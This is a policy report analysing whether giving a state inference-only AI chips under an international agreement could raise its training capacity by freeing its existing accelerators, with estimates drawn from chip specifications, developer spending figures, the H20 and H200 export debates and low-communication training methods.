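# Fungibility of compute when a state is given inference-only AI chips

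## Why inference-only chips are offered and how they can add to training

Compute is the processing work that AI chips do, and it is fungible to the extent that one chip can take over the work of another. As part of an international agreement on AI, a supplier might give a state chips that can run AI models but cannot train them. The aim would be to let the state share in the benefits of AI without giving it a new means of building a dangerous model. But if the state already runs models on general-purpose chips, it can move that work to the new chips and use the old ones for training. The new chips then add to the state's training capacity even though they cannot train models themselves.

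How much inference-only chips add to a state's training depends on how many AI chips it already uses to answer users' requests, since it can move those chips to training. A state with tens of thousands of them may have a great deal of compute to move, but a state with no AI chips of its own has none.

### Training, inference and two kinds of accelerator

A modern AI model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training means computing those weights from data. The chips pass a batch of data through the model, measure the error in its output, work backward through the model to find how each weight contributed to that error, and adjust the weights. A large run repeats this for weeks or months on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Training here also includes the experiments before a large run and the reinforcement learning after it, in which the model attempts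 tasks and software adjusts its weights according to how well it did.

Inference means running a model whose weights are already set. Somala's *Ban the H20* explains that inference involves far less arithmetic than training because it needs only the forward pass. But it needs fast memory, because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read back a stored record of the whole text so far. Much of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle during these reads. According to Somala, about 10 percent of that capacity is in use when a model is generating text, compared with 30 to 50 percent in training.

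Most people encounter inference as serving, which means running a model for users, for example to produce a chatbot's reply, a translation or a piece of code. Developers also run a good deal of inference for themselves, for instance to generate text for training the next model.

A general-purpose accelerator is an AI chip that can both train and run models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual example. An inference-only accelerator can run models but cannot usefully train them. The word "usefully" matters because people apply the label "inference-only" to chips that differ widely in how much training they allow.

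### Degrees of "inference-only"

Nvidia's H20 is at the permissive end of the range. Nvidia designed it for China after the United States tightened its export controls in 2023, and kept it just below the limits on processing power, which did not cover memory speed. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, said in ChinaTalk's August 2025 podcast episode *EMERGENCY POD* that the H20 is about seven times worse than the H100 at raw arithmetic but better on memory. Somala gives the H20 96 gigabytes of memory and a reading speed of 4.0 terabytes a second, against 80 gigabytes and 3.4 terabytes a second for the H100. The H20 therefore generates text about 20 percent faster than the H100 but trains models much more slowly.

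Chips that are slow at training can still be used for it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found it likely that the Chinese company Tencent had trained a large language model, Hunyuan-Large, on H20s. Using many chips can also make up for the weakness of each one. IFP counted pending Chinese orders in early 2025 at more than 1.3 million H20s. At a seventh of an H100's raw computing power each, these would equal about 185,000 H100s, before any loss from spreading a training run over so many slower chips. By a strict definition, the H20 is a general-purpose accelerator that is weak at training, and it became an "inference chip" mostly through design emphasis and marketing.

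According to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, some inference-optimised chips perform operations in the fixed order that inference requires and lack the operations for the backward pass. An ordinary company would struggle to train on them, but a capable state might manage it by sending the missing operations to other chips or by approximating them. Scher and Thiergart add that these chips' inefficiency at training is usually a by-product of optimising them for inference, whereas an agreement would need a chip on which training stays impractical even after researchers invent new training methods for it. They think making such a chip may be extremely difficult or effectively impossible. If it can be done, they expect development and testing to take at least two years, with mass production after that.

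The most restrictive option is a chip with one model's weights built into its circuits. The owner cannot train on it, because training changes weights and these are fixed, though its output could still serve as training data for another model. The owner also cannot run a different model on it. This makes the chip a less useful gift, since it goes out of date with its model, and limits how much of the recipient's existing inference it could take over.

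### Why a supplier would offer them

The case for giving chips away comes from the literature on AI benefit sharing, which *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits. The paper identifies three motives behind calls for benefit sharing: growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical aims of the states that lead in AI.

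The geopolitical motive matters most for an AI agreement. All states may gain from common safety standards, but each may still prefer not to join, especially if it fears that joining will hold back its own AI industry. A leading state can make joining more attractive by giving access to the benefits only to states that join. Dennis and colleagues compare such a bargain to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian uses of nuclear technology while trying to contain the military ones. They also suggest that sharing could make a race to build advanced AI less intense, because a state that expects a share of the benefits loses less if it comes second.

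Compute is attractive to share because it is flexible. Dennis and colleagues note that a recipient could use it to train new models, adapt existing ones or run applications. A supplier worried about dangerous models will see that flexibility as a risk. Dennis and colleagues also cite theoretical work on AI races, in which sharing technology can bring a lagging state close enough to the leader to tempt it into a contest it would otherwise have avoided.

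Supplying inference-only chips seems to preserve the bargain between supplier and state while removing the danger. Scher and Thiergart call these chips an excellent opportunity to get value from inference without imposing risks, provided the risks come from training and not from inference itself. The supplier could instead keep the chips at home and rent out access to them, but a state that wants self-determination has reason to prefer hardware in its own territory.

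### The fungibility argument

Suppose a state runs a chatbot for its citizens on H100s and then receives a shipment of H20s. It could train on the H20s directly, and each would provide about a seventh of an H100's arithmetic. Or it could move the chatbot to the H20s and train on the H100s this frees. An H20 generates text about 20 percent faster than an H100, so each one would free slightly more than one H100, which provides around eight times as much training arithmetic as using the H20 directly. These figures favour the second option because they assume that memory speed is the bottleneck, and an ordinary mix of requests would lower the ratio. Still, making the H20s unable to train would remove only the smaller source of training compute, because the state could still use them to free H100s.

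This report calls the result of the larger route the substitution effect. It is the extra training a recipient does, compared with what it would have done without the gift, by moving its own accelerators to training. The argument that a gift will have this effect requires five premises.

1. The recipient has general-purpose accelerators doing inference. If it owns none, or if all of them are already training, it has none to release.
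2. The given chips can do that inference. They have to run the same models at an acceptable speed, with software that the recipient's engineers can use.
3. The released accelerators can train. Somala describes Chinese "10,000-GPU clusters" that are in fact disconnected groups of chips in different places, adequate for inference and poorly suited to training a frontier model.
4. The recipient would choose to train with them. It might prefer to serve more users.
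5. No commitment stops it.

The argument fails if any one of these five is false, so a critic of a proposed gift has to establish all of them. In practice most of them will be partly true, so it is more useful to estimate how far the argument holds than to judge it simply true or false.

An analyst can measure the first four, at least roughly. The accelerators that now do inference which the given chips could do instead make up the transferable load, L. The number of general-purpose accelerators whose inference work the given chips could carry is the gift capacity, G. The gift can release no more than the smaller of the two, the release ceiling. The recipient turns some share of that ceiling to training, a, and each released accelerator does some fraction of the training work of one already in the training fleet, the training yield, y. If the recipient would otherwise have left those accelerators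 on inference, then

substitution effect = a × y × min(G, L),

counted in accelerators of the kind already in the training fleet.

For example, a hypothetical state uses 5,000 accelerators for inference that the new chips could do, and it receives enough chips to do the work of 8,000. The new chips can free at most 5,000 accelerators. If the state moves half of those to training, and each does 80 percent of the work of an accelerator in the training fleet, the gift adds the equivalent of 2,000 accelerators to its training. The gift adds nothing to training if the number of accelerators that can be freed, the share moved, or their relative performance is zero.

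The parties write the commitment themselves, so even if the measurements are unfavorable, a supplier can still draft terms that make the last premise false.

### The H20 debate of 2025

The closest thing to a real test of this argument was the dispute over selling H20 chips to China. Nobody proposed supplying them as part of a safety agreement, but people still had to decide whether it is safe to give a rival chips that are good at inference and poor at training.

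The H20 went on the market in early 2024. Somala cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia made more than a million that year, most of which probably went to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped the sales by sending Nvidia a letter, which was quicker than issuing a new regulation. It reversed the decision in July, and in August President Trump described a deal under which the US government would take 15 percent of the revenue. Meanwhile, Chinese agencies warned of security risks in foreign chips and summoned Nvidia's representatives, and Chinese officials later blocked H20 purchases.

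Much of the American argument over the H20 concerned what the chip could be used for directly. IFP, for example, wanted the sales stopped because inference had become part of model development, with developers using it to generate training data and carry out reinforcement learning.

*A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, an essay by the policy writer Anton Leicht, includes the substitution argument, though it reconstructs the best case for selling without quite endorsing it. Leicht starts by observing that a country with only H20s lacks the hardware to build a competitive frontier model. But China had other chips too, and he acknowledges that exports free up this existing capacity. For example, smuggled training chips that currently have to do inference could go back to training once H20s took over that work.

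If chips can substitute for one another like this, sorting exports by each chip's intended use makes little sense. Leicht reports that the broadest version of this reasoning has led to a "total compute" view, in which the main aim of export controls is to keep China's total compute below some threshold.

Leicht's reply does not dispute the mechanism, but considers what a limit on total compute would mean to China. As he reads it, American policy had targeted China's ability to develop frontier models and left its wider economy alone, and Beijing had adjusted to that. A cap on all compute would not pass for a narrow security measure, because AI runs on compute, the American government itself describes AI as a core driver of the economy, and China has said publicly that it means to use AI throughout its industries. The cap would therefore limit China's economy, or at least China will see it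 that way, and Leicht fears that it would respond by escalating. He allows that the shift in policy might be the right call, but thinks its advocates understate how large it is.

This is a serious objection to one remedy. It leaves open how many smuggled chips were doing inference and whether their owners would have used them for training. Leicht gives no figure for either, and without one the fungibility argument can support either a ban or inaction. The objection also has less force against a negotiated gift than against an export ban, because a state that accepts the gift agrees to its conditions, and these can be limited to the accelerators the gift frees up rather than covering the rest of the state's economy.

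Heim took a position close to the total compute view that same summer, mainly because of the number of chips involved. He granted that the H20 is not a great training chip and that the existing controls were still meeting their training goal, but he worried about volume, saying, "If I could ask for one thing, please reduce the quantity." The American commerce secretary had estimated Huawei's 2025 output of Ascend AI chips at 200,000, while H20 sales were projected to reach as many as a million. Heim thought the debate would have been vastly different if the sale had been for a few thousand H20s, or even 200,000.

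Heim also argued for counting chips instead of classifying them because AI keeps changing, which makes it hard to write rules that stop training and permit everything else. Models that reason at length before answering had made inference more valuable within months, and some of the text they produce is used to train their successors. A limit on quantity does not depend on separating training from inference correctly. It restricts the capacity given, and therefore the most that substitution can add to training, even if no outsider knows how the recipient divides its own accelerators between the two.

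Heim objected to the 15 percent deal because it brought in only money, but said he would accept H20 sales in return for real concessions on national security. A supplier that gives chips away under an agreement makes the same kind of trade, asking for commitments instead of money.

### The debate in 2026

During 2026 the argument moved to a stronger chip, the H200, which belongs to the same Nvidia generation as the H100. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes it as a processor for both training and running advanced models. The US government began considering H200 export applications case by case in January and approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Substitution matters little with a chip like this, since the buyer can train on it directly.

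A limit on quantity similar to Heim's did appear. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the Chinese mainland. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. On 17 November, Nvidia said that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had no current plans to resume.

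Congress has been moving toward tighter rules. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The main bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after the H200. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was still defending sales to China that week (ABC News, 2026, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*).

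Of the chips discussed here, the closest to a true inference-only accelerator is a version of Nvidia's language processing unit (LPU) tailored for Chinese customers. In August 2026, Liu's *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip* reported, citing two employees, that Nvidia would begin small shipments by the end of the year, though Nvidia says it does not plan to sell the chip. The LPU uses technology licensed from the start-up Groq. It works beside a general-purpose accelerator and speeds up decoding, the stage of inference at which a model writes its answer token by token.

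Nvidia reportedly adapted its Groq 3 LPU for China by changing only the software. According to the original report, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*, the silicon was the same as in the version announced in March, because that design already complied with American export rules. Nvidia had built the LPU to accompany its Vera Rubin system, which it cannot sell in China, so its engineers had reportedly rewritten the program that divides work between the two processors so that the LPU could run with chips available to Chinese buyers. Nvidia called the report incorrect. AsiaOne's *Nvidia denies report it is rolling out China AI chip by year-end* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had no LPU sales in China and no China-specific LPU on its roadmap.

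The LPU is a real product, whatever happens to that plan. Nvidia said in August that its Groq 3 LPX, an inference accelerator for data centres, was in full production (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia Groq 3 LPX enters full production for faster agentic AI inference*). A state that received LPUs could use them to decode its chatbots' answers, freeing some of the accelerators that do this now. It would have to keep others on inference, because an LPU of this design needs a general-purpose chip to handle the rest of each request.

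## Counting the accelerators a gift could release

An estimate of the substitution effect starts with two counts: how many of the recipient's accelerators are doing inference that the given chips could take over (the transferable load, L), and how many accelerators' inference the given chips could carry (the gift capacity, G). Both enter the formula introduced above:

substitution effect = a × y × min(G, L).

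This section gives G and L. The next two give the training yield, y, and the share moved to training, a. Unmet demand for serving could lower that share. G and L have to be in the same unit, such as H100s. If one is much smaller than the other, only the smaller one needs to be precise.

### What AI developers spend on inference

Developers seldom disclose how many chips serve their users, though DeepSeek has. More is known about their spending. The research institute Epoch AI has used company accounts and press reports to separate spending on inference from spending on research and development (R&D), which covers experiments and training runs. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports a roughly even split for OpenAI in 2025, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the R&D half at about $8 billion.

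| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

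The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai are the firmest because both Chinese developers listed their shares in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates, which rest on press reports, somewhat speculative. The inference figure comes from a reported gross margin of 40 percent on revenue of $4.5 billion, which leaves $2.7 billion as the cost of serving. The OpenAI figure for 2024 includes a guess about accounting. OpenAI reportedly booked $1 billion of research compute after spreading the cost over several years, and Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion. Without that adjustment, inference would be 31 percent of the total.

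If each developer had 10,000 identical accelerators and divided them as it divides its money, OpenAI in 2025 would have had about 5,000 on inference, MiniMax about 2,100, and Z.ai fewer than 500. Even a very large gift to Z.ai could have freed only those few hundred for R&D, adding about 5 percent to the 9,500 or so already used for it. Z.ai took in $27 million in that half-year and spent $312 million, so it was building models well ahead of the demand for them. A state with a young national AI developer may be in a similar position.

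Epoch's even split for OpenAI is open to question. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported from audited accounts that Microsoft charged OpenAI $10.59 billion for R&D in 2025 and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue. If the second charge is all inference, inference was 36 percent of the two together. These charges don't disprove Epoch's figure, because they come from one supplier and the cost-of-revenue line may include more than compute. But the difference in chips is large. Epoch estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. Inference would account for about 870,000 of them at half and about 630,000 at 36 percent.

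Anthropic's 2026 filing for a stock-market listing is more recent but harder to use. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). By the end of September the total had reached $18.8 billion, on revenue of $33.2 billion, but it includes spending beyond serving customers, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a research firm that covers private companies. Estimating inference spending from revenue, as Epoch did for 2025, no longer works either. Anthropic spent about 60 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue in 2025. At that rate, inference would have cost $19.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than the company spent on all its compute and infrastructure. Inference has evidently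 become cheaper relative to revenue, but the total is not enough to calculate by how much.

If a recipient publishes no accounts, theory gives a starting point for estimating how much of its compute goes to inference. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, a developer can get the same quality of answer by training a model for longer or by using more compute each time the model runs. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training lets it cut inference tenfold, it can do the same job with 10 units of each, a total of 20 instead of 101. More generally, if raising training compute T by β orders of magnitude reduces inference compute I by α orders of magnitude, the total is lowest when αI = βT. Inference is then a fraction β/(α + β) of the total. That fraction is half if the trade is one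 for one, and a third if one order of magnitude more training saves two orders of magnitude of inference.

OpenAI and Anthropic were close to this range in 2025. Z.ai was far outside it, and its spending would be optimal only if one extra order of magnitude of training compute saved about twenty orders of magnitude of inference compute. The theory assumes that a developer knows how much demand there will be for its model, and it leaves out experiments, which Epoch AI thinks took most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. Half is therefore a reasonable first guess for a state with a large, established AI service, but it is probably far too high for a state whose developers have few users.

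### From spending to chips

A share of spending equals a share of chips only if every chip costs the same per hour, which is rarely the case. Epoch AI cites an August 2025 survey that put long-term rental at $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $3.96 for a GB300, a newer and much faster Nvidia chip. Prices also depend on the length of the contract. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed a fall in its margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. A developer that rents in a hurry to keep up with its users may pay far more per chip for inference than for training. If it spends 40 percent of its budget on inference but pays twice as much per chip-hour there, only 25 percent of its chips are doing inference.

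Annual spending also reflects the average size of a fleet that may have grown several-fold during the year. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Anthropic's cloud bill that year was about 42 percent of OpenAI's, but OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic's power capacity in December was roughly three-quarters of its own. An analyst who scaled Anthropic's fleet from its bill alone would have arrived at little more than half the capacity in the memo. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have grown late in the year, that its chips may be cheaper or use more power for the same work, or that the two figures may rest on different accounting. The capacity figure is also one company's estimate of a rival, so it may be inaccurate.

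The count also depends on who can reassign the chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models on their own platforms, and Anthropic pays for the compute. Epoch estimates that this compute was roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's total in 2025, and Anthropic may be unable to move those chips to research. Microsoft, by contrast, ran OpenAI's models for its own products without OpenAI paying for the compute, so compute equal to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet may have been missing from OpenAI's figures. For a gift to a state, L should include every accelerator that the state, or a company acting with it, could move to training. A government that can direct both its developers and its cloud companies has a larger L than one calculated from its developers' accounts.

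Those accounts also miss inference unrelated to chatbots. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest goes to recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Industry analysts guessed in mid-2025 that these systems used 50 to 60 percent of Meta's accelerators, counting both training and inference. A state with large internet companies may therefore have more accelerators running recommender systems than chatbots. Those recommender accelerators belong in L only if the given chips can run recommender models, and a chip like Nvidia's LPU, which speeds up text generation, may be of little use for that.

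An inventory would avoid most of these problems. For each model in service, the recipient would list the number and type of accelerators running it, who controls them and how heavily they are used. A supplier that cannot get an inventory has to use spending shares instead and should allow for a wide margin of error.

### Inference inside model development

The R&D column in the table also includes inference. Developers use models to write synthetic data (text or worked solutions for training another model) and to grade other models' output. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes trial answers to a set of problems, and a program or a second model grades them. After each weight update, the developer copies the new weights to the chips that generate the next round of answers.

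Reinforcement learning can take up a considerable share of accelerator time. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that a chip uses 15 to 35 percent of its arithmetic capacity in pre-training, the long initial run on a large body of text, but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning, because so much of reinforcement learning is inference. These are modelling assumptions, not measurements. At the middle of each range, the same amount of arithmetic takes twice as much chip time in reinforcement learning as in pre-training. If reinforcement learning accounted for a fifth of a developer's training arithmetic and pre-training for the rest, reinforcement learning would take up a third of the chip time.

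This could change the result for a developer like Z.ai. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of its R&D compute went on writing and grading trial answers. Inference would then be 24 percent of all its compute instead of 5 percent, and L would be five times as large. Writing trial answers is already part of training, but freeing an accelerator from it still adds to training, because the given chip takes over that work and the accelerator can do something else.

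How much of this work the given chips can take over depends on whether they can load new weights. A chip with one model built into its circuits can generate synthetic data, and it can grade answers if that model is a good enough judge. It cannot generate the attempts that reinforcement learning needs, because the model in training changes after every round while the built-in model stays the same. Training on another model's answers has some value, but reinforcement learning works mainly by correcting a model's own attempts. An H20, by contrast, can load new weights after each round if its connection to the training chips is fast enough.

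The formula leaves out another way the gift can add to training. The recipient could leave all its accelerators where they are and use the given chips to generate more trial answers or synthetic data than it otherwise would have. This is not substitution, because no accelerator moves. An analyst should estimate it separately, without counting the same given chip both here and in G.

### States with few accelerators

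For most states these refinements make little difference, because they have few accelerators to divide. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found that only 39 countries had public cloud regions, which are groups of data centres where companies rent out computing. Only 30 of those countries had regions with GPUs, the family of chips that includes the H100. The United States and China together had 49 of these GPU-equipped regions, and the rest of the world had 52. The three researchers call countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North", those with chips suited only to inference the "Compute South", and those with no GPUs a "Compute Desert".

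Computing power is even more concentrated than cloud regions. Gomes also cites Epoch data showing that the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters and China about 15 percent, which leaves around a tenth for everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 was about 16 million H100 equivalents, assuming that chips take three months to install. A tenth of that is 1.6 million, slightly less than Epoch's estimate for OpenAI alone. The comparison is rough because the shares come from a dataset of large clusters rather than a full census of chips.

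A country that appears on the map may still have a small L. The accelerators in a cloud region belong to the cloud company, which is often foreign, and its customers decide what to run on them. A government with no power over the company or its customers cannot switch the accelerators to training. Compute South chips may not be general-purpose accelerators, in which case they do not count towards L.

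Even where L is near zero today, it can grow between when an agreement is signed and when the chips are delivered. Epoch estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A supplier should therefore also count the accelerators a recipient has on order for inference. A state that had planned to buy 5,000 H100s to run a public chatbot could run it on the given chips instead, buy the H100s anyway and use them for training.

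### Converting the given chips into accelerators replaced

For recipients that have accelerators to release, G is the number of donated chips multiplied by a replacement ratio, r. The ratio is the throughput of one donated chip divided by the throughput of one of the recipient's accelerators on the same work. For a language model, throughput is the number of tokens a chip handles per second across all its users.

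Epoch's H100 equivalents, the common unit for counting AI chips, give the wrong answer here because they compare chips by theoretical 8-bit performance. By that measure, 10,000 H20s count as about 1,400 H100s, but they generate text 20 percent faster than H100s, so they could take over the text generation of 12,000. According to IFP, Huawei's Ascend 910C reportedly has about 60 percent of an H100's inference performance, so 10,000 of those would replace about 6,000. These general ratios are a starting point, but r depends heavily on what the recipient's users ask for.

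The H20's advantage is in writing answers, not in reading users' prompts. A chip can process all the words of a prompt together, so arithmetic is usually the bottleneck there, and the H20 is about seven times slower than the H100. If p is the share of the H100s' time that now goes to reading prompts, then for an H20

r = 1 / (7p + (1 − p)/1.2).

If no time goes to reading (p = 0), r is 1.2, and the same 10,000 H20s could replace 12,000 H100s. If a tenth of the time goes to reading, r falls to 0.69 and they could replace 6,900. If half does, r falls to 0.26 and they could replace about 2,550. A service that summarises long documents would be near the low end of this range, and one that writes long answers to short questions would be near the high end.

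A capable recipient would avoid much of this loss by dividing the work. Suppose it serves users with 10,000 H100s, which spend half their time reading prompts. It could keep 5,000 for that and have H20s write all the answers. About 4,200 H20s would free the other 5,000 H100s, whereas 10,000 H20s handling whole requests would free only half as many. The recipient would need a fast network to pass each conversation's stored record between the two types of chip. Nvidia's LPU divides the work in a similar way, and an analyst should assume that a state with good engineers will do the same. Under this arrangement, L is the 5,000 accelerators that write answers, and r returns to 1.2.

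Memory can reduce G to zero. The chips that run a model have to hold its weights and the stored records of its conversations. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, a single copy fills 35 H100s or 30 H20s before any records are stored. A gift of 20 H20s could not run that model, however fast each chip was. With smaller models, the H20's extra memory is an advantage. A model that takes up 70 gigabytes leaves 10 gigabytes free on an H100 and 26 on an H20, enough for the records of more than twice as many conversations.

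The length of those conversations matters for the same reason. In a standard language model, doubling the length of the text roughly doubles the record the model stores of it, so a chip can handle about half as many conversations at once and must read back more data for each token it generates. A ratio measured on short chats may be badly wrong for a service that works through legal files or large programs.

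Response time affects how many accelerators a gift could release, and it is easy to overlook. A chip can read the model's weights once for a whole batch of users, so larger batches raise total throughput but make each user wait longer. Vendors have reason to quote throughput with large batches. If the donated chip has to halve its batch to meet the recipient's limit on waiting time, it will deliver little more than half the quoted throughput. A fair comparison holds the donated chip and the accelerator it would replace to the same limit. Nobody is waiting for synthetic data, so the same gift may replace more accelerators in generating it than in running a chatbot.

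Chips that can run only some of the recipient's models need a separate calculation for each model. Suppose a shipment of fixed-weight chips could do the work of 6,000 accelerators, but only 2,000 accelerators run the model built into them. The gift releases 2,000, and the spare capacity is useless even if 10,000 other accelerators are running different models. For chips that load their weights, coverage depends mainly on software. The analyst should deduct unsupported models from L but not also from G, because the chips can spend all their time on the models they do support. Coverage also depends partly on the recipient's choices, since a government may switch its chatbot to a different model if that frees several thousand H100s.

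The best way to settle r is to run a sample of the recipient's requests on both kinds of chip, under the same limit on response time. If the real requests are private, the two sides could use artificial ones of the same lengths. The trial should reproduce the busiest hour of the week, because if the given chips can handle only average traffic, the recipient will have to keep some of its own accelerators on call for the peaks, and those will not be available for training.

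## Estimating how much training the released accelerators could do

An analyst can estimate the training yield, y (a released accelerator's training work relative to one already in the training fleet), as a product of three numbers:

y = c × e × h,

where c is the released chip's speed relative to the chips in the training fleet, e is the share of that speed it keeps when it has to work with other chips over the available links, and h is the share of the day it is free to train. If a released chip is half as fast as those in the training fleet, keeps 80 percent of its speed and can train for 90 percent of the day, its yield is 0.36.

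How much training an accelerator can do depends on the job as well as the chip. An accelerator that adds almost nothing to a large training run may be as good as any other for a small experiment.

### Slow links, old chips and busy hours

In a conventional large training run, each chip works on its own share of the data, and the chips must combine their results before any can start the next step, so slow links make them wait. Suppose a state trains a model of 10 billion weights at two sites joined by a connection of 10 gigabits a second. At two bytes per weight, each exchange moves 20 gigabytes and takes 16 seconds. If the arithmetic in each step takes 5 seconds, the chips work for 5 seconds in every 21, and e is about 0.24.

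A company that only serves models has little reason to pay for fast links between its sites, because one user's request does not depend on another's. For the same reason, the disconnected Chinese clusters that Somala describes are adequate for serving. Such a company may even prefer many small sites close to its users.

Small sites may also be unable to hold the model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, a single copy takes up 671 gigabytes, which is more than eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold. Training takes several times as much memory, because the chips also store corrections and running averages for the weights.

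The value of c is lower when the freed chips are older, as they will be if the recipient keeps its newest chips for training and serves users with the rest. Rental prices give a rough idea of how much lower. At the August 2025 prices given earlier, an H100 cost about a third as much per hour as a GB300, so c might be about 0.33 for an H100 that joins a fleet of GB300s.

Using old and new chips in the same run can waste even that. Suppose 1,000 new chips and 1,000 old chips that are half as fast take equal shares of each batch. The new chips finish first and wait, so all 2,000 do no more work than the 1,000 new ones would alone, and the old chips have a yield of zero. Engineers can avoid this by giving the old chips a smaller share or a separate job, which brings c back to 0.5.

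The last fraction, h, depends on how many of the released accelerators the recipient has to keep on call for the busiest hours. Suppose it keeps a fifth of them on call and needs them for six hours a day. Then h is 0.8 if the on-call accelerators sit idle the rest of the time, and 0.95 if they run training jobs that can stop and restart. An analyst who has already reduced G to allow for the busiest hour should not make the same deduction again.

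### Training methods that tolerate slow links

Researchers have found ways to train with far less communication. The best known is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Each site receives a copy of the model and trains it on its own data for many steps without contacting the others. It then sends the difference between its old weights and its new ones. The software averages these differences across sites, updates the shared model with the average, and sends the new version back for another round.

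If the two sites in the example exchanged results every 500 steps instead of every step, their chips would work for about 42 minutes and then wait 16 seconds. The chips would be busy more than 99 percent of the time, up from 24 percent.

According to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), developers have used methods like DiLoCo to train models of up to 10 billion parameters with as little as one five-hundredth of the usual communication. DiLoCo with up to eight copies of the model matched conventional training on a standard text dataset, and it can tolerate delays of several seconds at each exchange.

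The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can reduce its quality even when the chips stay busy. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), which deals with slow, consumer-grade connections, describes how failed exchanges can make training unstable. It proposes letting sites mix their results without all synchronising at once, and finds a trade-off between keeping chips busy and keeping training stable. An estimate of e should therefore include any loss of quality. If a scattered run needs 10 percent more chip time to produce an equally good model, e is about 0.9 even if no chip ever waits.

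Ordinary DiLoCo also makes every site wait for the slowest one. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version that avoids this wait. Each group of chips keeps training its own copy of the model while a central program collects updates from the groups that are ready, as long as there are enough of them. The program gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, so a group of old chips can contribute without holding back the others. The groups exchange updates in the background without pausing training, so a slow link need not leave chips idle. The resulting models did about as well in tests as conventionally trained ones.

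Together, these methods suggest that distance alone need not make y small, but the DeepMind researchers used about a thousand real chips and simulated the larger fleets. Each group also has to hold a complete copy of the model, which rules out the smallest sites for the largest models. The simulations measured how well the method copes with broken chips, which matters most in enormous fleets. If each chip fails about once a year, 2.4 million chips do useful work 40 percent of the time as a single group and 86 percent of the time as sixteen groups. With 150,000 chips, a single group does useful work 88 percent of the time, so a state that released a few thousand accelerators would gain little from the method's resilience to failures.

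### Most research compute does not go to final runs

A recipient may not need to link its released accelerators. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated for Epoch AI how much of three developers' research compute went to the final training runs for their released models.

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
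|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments of various sizes, synthetic data, tests of new ideas and models that the companies never released. Many of these jobs fit on a few chips at one site, so slow links to other sites do not matter. A hundred small experiments can run at a hundred sites at once, and researchers need only send the results back. For such jobs, e can be close to 1.

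The error margins are wide. Denain and Wu calculated the cost of each final run from an estimate of the arithmetic it took and assumptions about how efficiently the chips ran and what an hour on one cost. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models and falls to about 12 percent without them, although that is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs make up a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending. Spending is the more useful measure for estimating y because it roughly tracks the chip time each activity uses.

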